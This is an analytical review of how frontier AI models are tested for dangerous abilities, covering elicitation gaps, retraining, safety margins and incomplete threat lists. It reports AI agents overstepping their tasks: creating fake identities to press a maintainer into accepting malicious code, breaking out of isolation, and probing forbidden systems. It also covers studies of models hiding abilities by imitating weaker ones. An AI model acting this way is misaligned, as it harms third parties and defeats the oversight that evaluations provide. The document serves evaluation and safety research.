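and, once the true level is well above zero, the average shortfall is about 1/k. Doubling the sensitivity therefore halves the average shortfall.

Bova and colleagues set a danger threshold at level 5 and let AI systems advance one level per time step until they reach level 10. They compare strong testing with weak testing that has a quarter of the sensitivity. Their results are consistent with a sensitivity of 2 for strong testing and 0.5 for weak testing.

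| Testing | Chance of never noticing that a system has crossed the threshold | Average delay when testers do notice |
|---|---|---|
| Strong at every level | Almost 0 | 0.5 steps |
| Weak at every level | Just under 10% | 1.5 steps |
| Strong up to level 6, almost none above | About 10% | Just under 0.5 steps |
| Weak up to level 6, almost none above | About 40% | 1.27 steps |

Weak testing at every level is about as likely to detect the crossing as strong testing that nearly stops at level 6. If the threshold is above level 6, both have an over 80% chance of missing the crossing.

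The estimate also gets worse as systems improve. In the case where strong testing nearly stops at level 6, the sensitivity above that level is only 0.1. The formula gives an average shortfall of about 0.5 when systems are at level 6 and about 3.6 at level 10. Anyone looking only at the test results would see danger levelling off when it was rising as fast as before.

Bova and colleagues recommend dividing a fixed testing budget between dangers close to the current estimate and the threshold. They conclude that testers who spend everything near the current estimate fall further behind over time, because they aim the next tests using an estimate that is already too low. If testers spend everything on the threshold, they may detect the crossing, but they won't see the trend leading up to it, and governments may have no response ready. Bova and colleagues also argue against waiting, since a late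 start means doing more work in less time, with less knowledge of how quickly danger is rising.

They expect competition between companies to have the opposite effect. In their simulation, companies at first pay generously for new tests, then cut back as the rewards for releasing models grow. The tests already paid for keep the estimates accurate for a while, so the cuts seem harmless until AI systems outgrow those tests.

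The numbers are illustrative, and nobody should set a real budget from them. Bova and colleagues looked at published evaluations by METR and Apollo Research and concluded that real sensitivities would be hard to work out from them. A single scale of danger is also a large simplification, like a general-capability index. The most doubtful assumption is probably that tests at different levels miss things independently. If a whole set of tests uses the same poor prompting, they will all miss together, and large shortfalls will be more common than the formula predicts. The advice to start early and keep testing above the current level is more robust because it doesn't depend on exact numbers.

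### Whether testers are as good as attackers

Testers have some advantages over attackers. They can often use a version of the model without the filters that block dangerous requests, and sometimes one that hasn't yet been trained to refuse them. Some can also fine-tune the model. Testers inside the company probably have more of these advantages than outside testers, who often get limited access and little time.

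If a safety case relies on these advantages, it also relies on the company's security, because anyone who steals the weights can retrain the model too. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) wrote that experts say determined state actors could steal the weights of the best models. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company concluded in early April that Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and it moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy.

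Attackers who can wait may not need to steal a closed model. AISI found in 2026 that two leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain, were about as good at cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. So attackers may have to wait only about half a year after a closed model's release before they can retrain an open-weight model with similar cyber skill, although by then they would also gain less from stealing the original.

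A company that publishes its model's weights loses this advantage immediately, so its testers need to include retraining in the search. AISI studied protein models whose developers had filtered dangerous material out of the training data. The filtering worked, but AISI warned that its effect might not survive fine-tuning. A search without fine-tuning could therefore miss an ability that a user could restore.

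Attackers usually have more time than testers. Some testers told Axios in July 2026 that they were getting far less time than before to study models ahead of release, while the cost of computing was rising (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). Five people working for two weeks put in about 400 hours. One person working full time for a year puts in about 2,000, and can use tools that other people publish during that year. A developer can repeat the search after release, but someone else may already have found the ability by then.

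How much effort is enough also depends on who the attackers are. Barnett and Thiergart think testers can probably outdo amateurs but may not match a nation state. They add that outsiders can't easily judge a state's expertise because the information is classified. A state might not search very hard if its own specialists could do the same work without AI, but this is less reassuring when a model can do things the specialists can't, or can do ordinary work on a scale no team of people could manage. A developer would do better to name the attackers its search budget covers than to claim its testers are better than attackers in general.

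The comparison with attackers doesn't work for harm that a misaligned AI system causes on its own. It assumes that an ability is harmless until a person finds it. Such a system could use abilities that no person had drawn out, so limits on human attackers' time and skill would be irrelevant.

### Internet access after the incidents of 2026

Internet access is one of the most important parts of the search budget for cyber tests, since any real attacker has it. AISI used to allow it, partly so that agents could download tools and partly to match what a capable human attacker could do. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes what went wrong in July.

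AISI ran a cyber challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unrequested actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to press the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

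Two days after AISI discovered this, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models got into real computer systems during cyber tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but an outside tester's environment was connected to the internet by mistake.

Larger searches make such accidents more likely. If an agent does something harmful in one run out of 1,000, a search of 3,000 runs has a 95% chance of including at least one such run, by the same formula used for finding a rare ability. Anthropic adds that cyber tests favour persistence and creative ways around obstacles, which also lead an agent to go beyond its task.

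AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. By 1 October it had resumed most of its testing, with tighter controls on internet access and monitoring during tests, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Testers now have to justify internet access instead of getting it by default.

Outside organisations test Anthropic's unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. Anthropic has asked them to keep these tests offline by default, connected only to the model. It considers exceptions case by case, depending on whether testers can reliably detect and stop a run that goes beyond its task. KFBK News Radio's *Anthropic Halts Internet Access Amid AI Model Issues* (2026) reported that in October Anthropic also restricted internet access for its internal evaluations after its models had targeted government websites. OpenAI describes similarly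 moving training and evaluation to offline environments in *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

These restrictions are sensible, but they mean that many cyber tests now give a model fewer tools than an attacker would. How much this matters depends on what the model would have used the internet for. Testers can install software in advance and supply copies of manuals and lists of known flaws, but they can't easily simulate a real software maintainer who might fall for a fake identity. AISI had never before seen an agent target real people in this way, and a fully offline test would not have revealed this behaviour.

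Besides being safer, offline tests prevent a model from looking up a published solution to the challenge, so the result better measures the model's own skill. But a working attack is just as useful to an attacker whether the model devised it or found it online, so a test of what attackers could achieve should count both.

The new safeguards also affect how testers should count attempts, because Anthropic wants monitors to end any run in which a model breaks the rules of the exercise. Testers should not count these runs as failures, since an attacker would have let them continue. If monitors had stopped the ten runs in AISI's test, nobody would know how many would have succeeded, and counting them as failures could make the model look weaker than it is.

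Attempts at a task with no solution shouldn't count either. In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge appear unsolvable unless the agent went beyond its task. Anthropic now asks testers to check that each challenge is solvable before testing starts. AISI's runs also weren't fully independent, since one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

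Testers could estimate what offline tests miss by running an older, less dangerous model with and without internet access, under close supervision. If it solved 40% of the challenges online and 30% offline, they would know roughly how much to raise offline scores. This correction might be too small for a newer model, since stronger models may make better use of the internet.

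## Whether failed attempts can show that a model lacks an ability

When testers search hard for an ability and don't find it, the model may lack the ability, or the testers may not have found the right way to elicit it. Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that testers have no principled way to tell which is true.

### The case against ceilings

Since a model has an ability if any method would bring it out reliably,

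*ability = best result so far + whatever better methods would add,*

and a test measures only the first part. A model near its limit and a model far below it can fail in exactly the same way.

Models can also learn from what people put in their prompts. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model may be partly competent at each component of a dangerous task and learn the rest while working on it. For example, a model might have general knowledge of network attacks but no information about one company's routers. It would fail a test on those routers, but might pass if someone pasted the manual into the prompt.

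Developers also hope to get early warnings by testing for a *precursor*, a milder ability that they expect to appear before the dangerous one. They plan to add safeguards when a model shows it. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, list the plan's assumptions: the dangerous ability depends on the precursor, testers can bring the precursor out, and the gap between the two is large enough for a test to fall within it.

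Some abilities probably come in a fixed order. A model will likely manage basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door. But two abilities may also share a cause and arrive together, in which case the first gives no warning of the second. A better elicitation method could also bring out both at once.

Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish these assumptions and justify them, with outside experts reviewing the justifications. If the justifications were inadequate, development would have to stop. A developer that reported finding no dangerous ability would also have to explain why its testers would have found one if it existed. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) asks only that developers publish test results as lower bounds, along with the conditions under which they got them.

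The sceptics claim that a failed test is not strong evidence *on its own*. A developer can still combine the failure with evidence about how much scores usually rise with better testing methods. Failing by a wide margin is strong evidence that the model lacks the ability if those gains are usually small, but very weak evidence if better methods sometimes raise a score from 5% to 100%.

### How much better methods have added

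Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security team Project Zero, actually produced that jump in the buffer overflow tests that sceptics often cite. The original test gave each model a program's full source code and asked for a single input that would break the program, without letting the model write out any reasoning. Glazunov and Brand let the model reason, run Python, browse the code and watch the program in a debugger, and they checked its answers automatically.

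| Model | Original prompt, 1 attempt | Original prompt, 20 attempts | New tools, 1 attempt | New tools, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1% | 19% | 4% | 21% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2% | 20% | 71% | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0% | 1% | 1% | 26% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1% | 2% | 40% | 99% |

(GPT-4 Turbo's published score was 5%, but Glazunov and Brand got 2% when they reran the original test.)

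The original prompt did not tell the model that it needed to exploit a flaw. When Glazunov and Brand added a sentence saying so, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score rose from 26% to as much as 72% on 20 attempts.

A second set of tests, on other memory flaws, is more worrying for anyone who wants to set an upper limit on a model's ability. With the original prompt and better crash detection, GPT-4 Turbo scored 32% after both ten and twenty attempts. With the new tools it scored 55%, so the scores had levelled off because of the method. A tester who saw only the earlier scores could easily have concluded that the model had reached its limit.

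However, the original test forbade the model to reason, which is an obvious handicap. The example therefore proves that careless tests can be badly wrong, but it is weaker evidence that careful tests can be.

Other techniques had also produced large gains by then. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, surveyed published ways of improving a finished model, including tools, prompts and fine-tuning. To compare them, they calculated a *compute-equivalent gain*,

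*gain = C′ / C,*

where C is the computing used to train the model and C′ is the computing that would have produced the same improvement through a bigger training run. Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and many were above 20. In one case, a model produced 100 answers to each maths problem and a fine-tuned copy picked the best. It beat a model trained with 26 times as much computing. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training.

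These figures probably overstate how much the techniques help, because researchers tend to publish the techniques that work and the tests on which they work best. Davidson and colleagues expected diminishing returns from combining techniques, but didn't have enough data to tell whether the total gain has a limit.

#### Measurements on newer models

Testers have become more careful since then, but they often still miss some of what a model can do. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, most of them at AISI, gave six models far more tokens than usual on five tests. They also let the models submit answers repeatedly and counted the best one.

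| Test | Usual token limit | Raised limit | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

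The gains varied a lot between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. The gains on the two software tests were small partly because the limit was raised only slightly. But raising the limit for HealthBench more than 600-fold had almost no effect, and a developer would want to see this kind of result before claiming that a model can't do better. Even on HealthBench, letting models submit more than one answer helped.

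In cybersecurity, most scores were still rising when the tokens ran out. The researchers also tested ten models on 71 capture-the-flag exercises, with a limit of 50 million tokens. All ten scores were still rising at the limit, by at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, so even 50 million tokens were too few to show how good the models were. On a single long simulated attack, with a limit of 100 million tokens, three of five models were still improving. The oldest and the newest had levelled off, probably because the attack was too hard for the oldest, while the newest was already completing most of the steps.

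Scaffolding still affects scores. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five models with three scaffolds on a set of general assistant tasks. For Claude Opus 4.7, the best scaffold beat the worst by 28 points on the harder tasks, or by 14 if runs lost to software errors count as failures. For GPT-5.5, the difference was 4 to 6 points. The comparison isn't perfect because one scaffold had different tools and every model had its reasoning mode switched off. Starace also cites Pimpale and colleagues (2025), who reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of a set of software problems with low-effort elicitation and 62.2% with high-effort elicitation.

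People no longer have to build the scaffolds themselves. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), AI models built them for a small model, GPT-5.4-mini, which then beat the full-sized GPT-5.4 on all four tests. The larger model had no scaffold, so the result doesn't show that the small one is more capable overall. But it is a problem for a developer who compares two models without scaffolds and assumes the weaker one can't outperform the stronger one, because an attacker can improve the weaker one with a scaffold.

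Published reports of failures often give too little detail for readers to judge how hard the testers tried. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited 18,574 papers that tested language models. Among the papers they could read in full that tested models with a reasoning mode, only 21% reported whether it was on. Only about 1% reported every relevant setting. The audit doesn't measure how much better the models would have done with good elicitation. In the paper's illustration, a coding score falls from 80.8% to 9.9% over nine downgrades, but most of the steps are estimates and several also switch to a different model.

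### Retraining as a test of absence

Developers can best answer the sceptics by training the model on the dangerous task and seeing whether it still fails. Suppose testers have 10,000 examples of flaws in login pages, with a working attack for each. They fine-tune the model on 9,000 and test it on the other 1,000. If it still can't write working attacks, a better prompt probably wouldn't have helped much.

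The testers should also run the same training on another model known to be capable of the task. If that model fails too, the training was inadequate, and the original failure is weak evidence that the ability is missing. If the model being tested succeeds after the training, the training may have taught it something new. This hardly matters for an open-weight model, since an attacker could do the same training, but it could make a closed model look more dangerous than it is.

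Researchers can measure how well retraining recovers hidden abilities by deliberately hiding one and asking testers to recover it. *What Lies Beyond Perception* summarises two such studies. Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) trained models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good examples often restored the hidden ability without the password. Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) found that prompting alone could restore performance on multiple-choice questions. But only fine-tuning worked on a programming task when they had also disrupted the model's internal processing.

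Experiments like these could turn "we tried hard" into a number. If q is the chance, before testing, that the model has the ability, and m is the chance that the testers would miss it, then after a failure

*P(model has the ability) = qm / (qm + 1 − q).*

Suppose q, the chance before testing that the model has the ability, is 50%. If the testers miss half of all hidden abilities, a failed test lowers that chance only to 33%. If they miss one in ten, it falls to 9%, and if they miss one in a hundred, to 1%. So a failed test can be good evidence that the model lacks the ability, though not proof, provided the testers know their miss rate. Estimating that rate takes a fair number of trials, because testers who recovered the hidden ability in all of 30 models could still have a miss rate of about 10%.

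The miss rate for deliberately hidden abilities is probably lower than the rate for other abilities. A model already has the full ability that a password hides, and a few examples may be enough to unlock it. An ability that the model would have to assemble from several half-learned skills could be much harder to bring out. The testers in these studies also know which ability they are looking for.

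#### Abilities beyond human examples

Fine-tuning on examples doesn't work when there are no examples, as with kinds of software flaw that no human has discovered. Researchers also can't hide a model's ability to find such flaws to see whether testers would recover it.

But training doesn't always need human examples. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts and the training strengthens whatever worked. Testers only need a way to recognise success, such as checking whether a program crashes. Davidson and colleagues describe a related early method, in which models wrote coding puzzles and solutions, a computer checked the solutions, and the models trained on the correct ones. The smallest model gained more from this than it would have from 22 times as much computing power in training. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) argues that if a dangerous ability doesn't appear even after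 reinforcement learning, the developer has a stronger safety case.

I think this answers part of the objection for software, where success is easy to check, but not much of it for biology. A computer can't check whether a new virus would spread, and running the experiment would be unthinkable. Even in software, the training works only if the model sometimes succeeds. If it never finds a new kind of flaw in a million attempts, there is no success to strengthen, and the testers still have to interpret the failure.

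### Leaving a safety margin

A developer can also leave room for the better methods that will come later. Davidson and colleagues suggest adding safeguards while a model is still below the dangerous level, so that later gains don't push it past that level. Their example is Anthropic's 2023 policy, under which a model passed a task if it succeeded at least 10% of the time, and crossed a threshold if it passed half of the tasks.

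Past gains offer a way to choose the size of the margin. Suppose a developer has records for n earlier models, each giving the amount by which the score rose in the year after release. If the next model is no different in kind from those, its gain is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. The chance that it will be larger than every earlier gain is therefore

*1 / (n + 1).*

With 19 earlier models, a margin as wide as the largest gain among them would fail 5% of the time. Reducing the risk to 1% would take 99 models, more than any developer has.

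The calculation also assumes that the next model will be like the earlier ones, which is doubtful. On a single attempt at the buffer overflow tests, the new tools added 3 points to GPT-3.5 Turbo's score and 69 to GPT-4 Turbo's. A margin based on the older model would have been far too small for the newer one. Glazunov and Brand explain that a model has to be fairly capable before it can use several tools together, so a better model may gain more from the same tools.

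The 2026 results also suggest that margins may need to grow. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually scored higher and solved harder tasks at large token limits, so a test with a small limit may underestimate newer models by more than older ones. The results went against Starace's prediction that the most capable models would depend least on their scaffolds.

### What a model can't tell apart

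The replies so far are all attempts to estimate the gain from better methods. *What Lies Beyond Perception*, from October 2026, identifies a case in which there would be no gain. If a model can't tell two inputs apart, it has to treat them the same way, so it will fail any task that requires different answers for the two.

One of the paper's examples is a model that reads every 8 as a 3. Show it one calculation that ends in 3 and another that ends in 8, and ask for the final digit. It gives the same answer both times, so it gets at least one wrong. Guessing doesn't help much. If it answers "3" with probability p and "8" otherwise, the chance that it gets both right is at most

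*p × (1 − p) ≤ 1/4.*

If testers show it each calculation five times, the chance of ten correct answers is at most one in 1,024.

This is an upper limit because the information the model needs never reaches it. The theory can therefore rule out an ability, but it can't show that a model has one. For example, a model that can tell 3 from 8 may still be very bad at arithmetic.

Testers also have to find out which inputs the model can't distinguish. Relying on its answers brings back the original difficulty, because the model may detect a difference that the prompts didn't lead it to use. Testers can't assume that the model is performing as well as it can either, because the paper proves that no test of behaviour alone can expose a model that exactly imitates a weaker one.

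#### Whether tools remove the limit

Suppose somebody gives the model a program that scans the page and turns digits into words. The model now receives "three" and "eight", which it can tell apart, and it answers correctly. Whether the limit is gone depends partly on what "the model" means. If it means the neural network alone, the network still can't tell the two digits apart and has only received a different input. If it means the whole system, adding the program has created a different system with a different limit. Under either definition, an attacker who adds the program gets correct answers.

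The program has to get the page from a source other than the model, because the model can't pass on a difference it doesn't detect. The software around a model can usually send the same file to both the model and the program.

The same applies to missing information. A model without network access can't determine whether a hospital has repaired a flaw in its login page, because its inputs are the same either way. One scan of the page would provide the answer. *LLM Capability Limits* (2026) makes the general point that looking something up, or restoring a record the model had lost, can change the limit of what the model can do.

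The theory is also of little use for ordinary text, because it counts copying as telling things apart. A model that can repeat any page of computer code word for word can, in this sense, distinguish every page from every other. The theory wouldn't show whether that model was unable to find any flaws in the code.

These limits are most useful when a developer controls all of a system's inputs. If a medical service receives only a patient's age and blood pressure, it can't reliably name the patient, since two people with different names may have the same age and blood pressure. Prompting or retraining wouldn't change that, but giving the service access to the hospital's records would.

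### Checking predicted ceilings

The practical dispute is about how often careful testers underestimate a model, and by how much. Testers could find out by predicting the most a model can do and then trying to get it to do more. Barnett and Thiergart conceded in 2024 that a good track record could justify some confidence in forecasts of future models, but said no such records existed. A record for existing models would be easier to build, because testers can retest the same model with better methods.

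Before a release, testers might predict that nobody will get the model above 20% on a certain set of cyberattacks within a year, using any tools and up to $100,000 of retraining. Other teams would then be paid to try to prove them wrong. If the testers made 40 such predictions with 95% confidence in each, about two should fail. Six or more failures would be a clear sign of overconfidence, because independent predictions that deserved 95% confidence would produce that many only about 1% of the time.

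The predictions wouldn't be independent, since one new tool could break a dozen ceilings at once. The record should therefore cover many models and several fields. It should also include how much effort went into breaking each ceiling, because a ceiling that nobody tried to break would provide no evidence. Open-weight models would be the easiest to include, as outsiders can keep a copy and retrain it.

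If most of the ceilings held, sceptics would have to explain why the next model should be different. They might be able to do so for abilities beyond those of any human, which the record could hardly cover. Barnett and Thiergart also warn that models may become dangerous within a few generations, which would leave little time to build a record from new releases alone.

Developers could start now with models they have already replaced, because they have the original test scores and people have since invented better tools. A developer could apply one fixed rule to all of the old scores, such as doubling them, and check how often the same models exceed the adjusted scores when tested with today's methods.

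## Dangerous abilities that nobody thought to list

A record of broken ceilings covers only abilities that somebody thought to test. For other abilities, a developer depends on its list of threats being nearly complete. A general-capability ceiling doesn't help with the developer's strongest model, because there is no stronger one to compare it with.

People disagree about how complete a list can be. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) states the company's belief that only "a limited number of AI capabilities" could pose new risks of severe harm. If so, experts can study each one in advance. Barnett and Thiergart expect evaluators to overlook some risks, because models learn differently from people and may acquire abilities that no expert would think of.

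### Are the serious dangers few and well known?

OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or badly injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Few things can do that much harm. An attacker would probably need something like a pathogen, a weapon or control over systems that millions of people rely on, and governments have studied all of these for decades. A developer that lists epidemics as a risk already has a reason to look for new ways an AI model might find to start one.

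OpenAI fully tracks an ability only if it could plausibly lead to severe harm that people couldn't have caused in the same way with the tools of 2021. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy, and evaluators must be able to measure the ability. The three areas that qualify are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI.

The requirement that evaluators can measure the ability makes surprises harder to catch, because it excludes abilities that nobody yet knows how to test, however dangerous. OpenAI keeps a second group of abilities for further research, which includes some of these, but an ability can't be added to it until somebody has thought of it.

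Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a language model that is also trained on genetic sequences and identifies a biological threat that people have missed. Even a model trained only on internet text learns from far more varied material than any person. They are more hopeful about testing for misuse, because they think evaluators could in principle find every way to cause harm that malicious people would find. An AI system acting on its own might use methods that no person would notice. But this distinction matters less as models get better at planning, since a criminal who can't think of a method can ask the model for one.

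OpenAI has also become more cautious about what it can establish in advance. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) cites "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability" as a reason safety cases for AI are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation.

Part of the disagreement is about how detailed the list should be. A broad entry such as "cyberattacks" covers almost any hacking ability a future model might have, but testers must choose particular tasks before they can test for it. A narrow entry such as "forging this type of digital signature" is easy to turn into a test, but a list of such entries will leave out a great deal. A list can therefore include nearly every broad category and still miss most of the specific abilities that testers would need to check.

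Even the categories differ between lists. OpenAI has thresholds for cyber abilities, but the table of thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no row for them. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI dropped persuasion from the dangers it tracks. But harmful manipulation is one of four categories in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union.

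Some of these differences only reflect where a company handles a risk. Anthropic states that its policy is "not designed to be comprehensive" and that it addresses other concerns elsewhere. Still, if the serious dangers were few and obvious, the lists would probably agree more closely.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

Cryptography keeps online messages private and lets a computer check that it is really connected to a bank. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced that each company, while testing models it had not yet released, had independently discovered ways to weaken some of the cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. The problem lies in the mathematics of those methods, so fixing a bug in one program wouldn't remove it.

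The companies said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public. The US government's newer post-quantum standards, designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers, rely on different mathematics and don't have these weaknesses. Both companies plan to move their systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

None of the three policies above names breaking cryptography as a dangerous ability. OpenAI's cyber thresholds describe automated attacks, previously unknown software flaws and new attack strategies. On a generous reading, a mathematical weakness could count as a software flaw. Anthropic has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up research in fields that matter to international security, which might include cryptography. But the examples Anthropic gives are energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself, and for now it tests only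 AI research. The four cyber tests named in Anthropic's summary of its September results for Claude Mythos 5.1 all concern software flaws.

However, the companies did think of this ability. According to the joint statement, they test their models' cryptographic abilities before release, partly to give defenders time to act. Governments had also spent years preparing for quantum computers that could break current cryptography, so experts already knew what harm to expect. The discovery is therefore good evidence that published threat lists leave out important abilities, but poor evidence that models have abilities no expert would name.

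There had also been a public warning in July 2026, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two attacks that its researchers found using Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for signing digital documents. The other was a faster attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES* reports that the model took about 60 hours on HAWK, and that the shortened AES had seven rounds (the full cipher with a 128-bit key has ten). Neither attack affected systems in use.

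So a milder form of the ability became public before the more serious one, which is the order that developers who test for precursors hope for. Outsiders can't tell how much warning this gave because the companies are withholding the dates of the later discoveries.

A published threshold could have settled in advance how good at breaking cryptography a model could become before it needed stronger safeguards. Instead, the companies announced along with the findings that they were increasing safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop such attacks. The companies also had well-defined problems to give the models, because cryptographers routinely try to break one another's systems. Testers in a field without this habit might not know where to start.

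### Other surprises in 2026, and a threat caught in time

An agent surprised the UK AI Security Institute in its July tests by inventing fake identities, but experts had already named this ability. OpenAI's 2025 list of abilities for further research included successful social engineering, which means tricking people into helping an attack.

The break-in at Hugging Face is similar. OpenAI warned in 2025 that a model able to get around isolation or monitoring could undermine the company's control of every other risk. Its models later got around isolation, and according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

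OpenAI later tested how models behave when a task is hard and a forbidden system might help. The National CIO Review's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Reaches ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Level* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get into off-limits decoy systems in 56% of these tests, which OpenAI ran without the safeguards it uses in its products. A newer model, Astra, kept to its task. These results reflect what a model chooses to do as well as what it can do, and a list of abilities alone would not cover those choices.

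Astra is also the best example of a company catching a listed threat before release. OpenAI's highest cyber threshold, "Critical", includes finding unknown flaws and developing working attacks on many well-protected systems without human help. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that after several days of internal tests it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It slowed the model's development and expanded testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so.

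OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that before launch the company isolated the model more strictly, encrypted saved copies and began monitoring all of its work. In tests that tried to get round its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The list was useful because OpenAI had decided in advance what to look for and how to respond. But the warning came only before release, since Astra already had the ability when the tests found it.

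In all these cases, experts had named the ability or easily could have, but sometimes they had no test for it or no agreed point at which to act. That supports OpenAI's view that experts can name most serious dangers, but it also means that naming them is only a small part of the work. The public record may be misleading, though, because experts might not recognise an ability that none of them could have imagined, and it then wouldn't appear among the known cases.

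### Having a model write the tests

One way to find unlisted abilities is to have an AI model invent the tests. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) call their method *automated capability discovery*. One model, the "scientist", proposes a task and writes the instructions and a way to score the answers. The system discards proposals that are too similar to tasks it already has. A second model, the "subject", which can be another copy of the same model, attempts the remaining tasks, and either code or an AI judge scores its answers. The results go into an archive. For each new proposal, the scientist sees some of the earlier tasks from the archive and has to come up with something interestingly different.

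Lu, Hu and Clune used the method on models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families. It produced thousands of distinct tasks, which they grouped into dozens of broader areas, and revealed surprising abilities and failures. The automatic scores closely matched human judgments in a survey.

This method takes little effort and goes beyond what a single team would think of. The human survey supports the scoring of the tasks that the scientist model proposed, but it provides no evidence about tasks that the model didn't propose. A scientist model with the same training as the subject may have the same blind spots. Using several different models as scientists would help, as would asking them for ways to cause harm instead of interesting tasks in general.

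The attack on HAWK shows that the method would also need a lot of model time. Almost any scientist model could propose "break this signature scheme", but Mythos Preview needed about 60 hours to do it. Giving 5,000 proposed tasks 60 hours each would take 300,000 hours of model time, or about 34 years for a single copy. A developer could run thousands of copies at once, but it would probably try most tasks briefly and miss abilities that take many hours of work.

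Scoring may be difficult too. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that a complete attack like the one on HAWK is very easy to check, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers keys and signs messages. A subtle speedup, like the AES result, is much harder. A computer-checked proof can help, but human experts often still have to check that the theorem states what the researchers meant. An automatic search would therefore find abilities with a clear sign of success more easily than abilities that take expert judgment to recognise, such as good advice on designing a weapon.

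### Estimating how much is missing

If an automatic search keeps finding new kinds of ability, the list is clearly incomplete. Statisticians have a way to estimate how often the next find will be new. I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the basic idea to Alan Turing. In a random sample of N items,

*chance that the next item is of a new kind ≈ f₁ / N,*

where f₁ is the number of kinds that appear exactly once in the sample.

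If testers draw 1,000 tasks that a model can do, and 150 kinds of task appear exactly once, they can estimate that about 15% (150/1,000) of further draws will be of kinds they haven't seen. This is because any of the 1,000 tasks could have been the last one drawn. It would have been of a new kind at that point only if no other task in the sample was of the same kind, which is true of 150 of them.

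This estimate is useful when the categories are fixed and the source is stable. A company could sort each month's user requests into the same categories and watch how the estimate changes. If it fell from 15% to 1% as the sample grew, the company would know that it had seen most of what people currently ask for.

For dangerous abilities, no fixed way of sorting tasks into kinds exists, and the estimate depends heavily on which one the testers choose. They could sort the same 1,000 tasks in any of these ways:

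| How testers sort the tasks | Kinds that appear once | Estimated chance that the next task is of a new kind |
|---|---|---|
| Ten broad areas, such as cybersecurity | 0 | 0% |
| Narrower skills, such as finding flaws in login pages | 150 | 15% |
| Every task as its own kind | 1,000 | 100% |

People can make the list look complete by sorting abilities into broad areas, or hopeless by counting every task separately. The December findings would include no new kind of ability under the first way of sorting, but would include one under the third.

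The estimate also relies on the testers' sample resembling the way dangers arise. An attacker searches for a task that works instead of drawing tasks at random. If one task in a million reveals a catastrophic ability, a random sample of 1,000 has only about a 0.1% chance of including it. Even if the estimate correctly predicts that 1% of further draws will be of new kinds, it doesn't show whether those kinds include harmless word puzzles or attacks on power stations. A more capable model would also change the pool being sampled.

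Testers can't simply apply the formula to the archive from automated capability discovery either. The program throws away repeats, so nearly every kind in the archive would appear only once and the estimate would be close to 100%. Recording the discarded proposals would restore some of the counts, but the tasks still wouldn't be random draws because the scientist chooses each one after seeing earlier ones.

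A related method compares two lists that different teams have written independently. If one team finds 20 routes to a harm, another finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. The teams have found 25 between them, so about five are missing. Ecologists estimate fish populations similarly, by marking fish and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. But two teams of security experts have probably read the same papers, so their lists will overlap more than independent lists would, and the estimate of what is missing will be too low. The teams also have to agree on when two routes count as the same.

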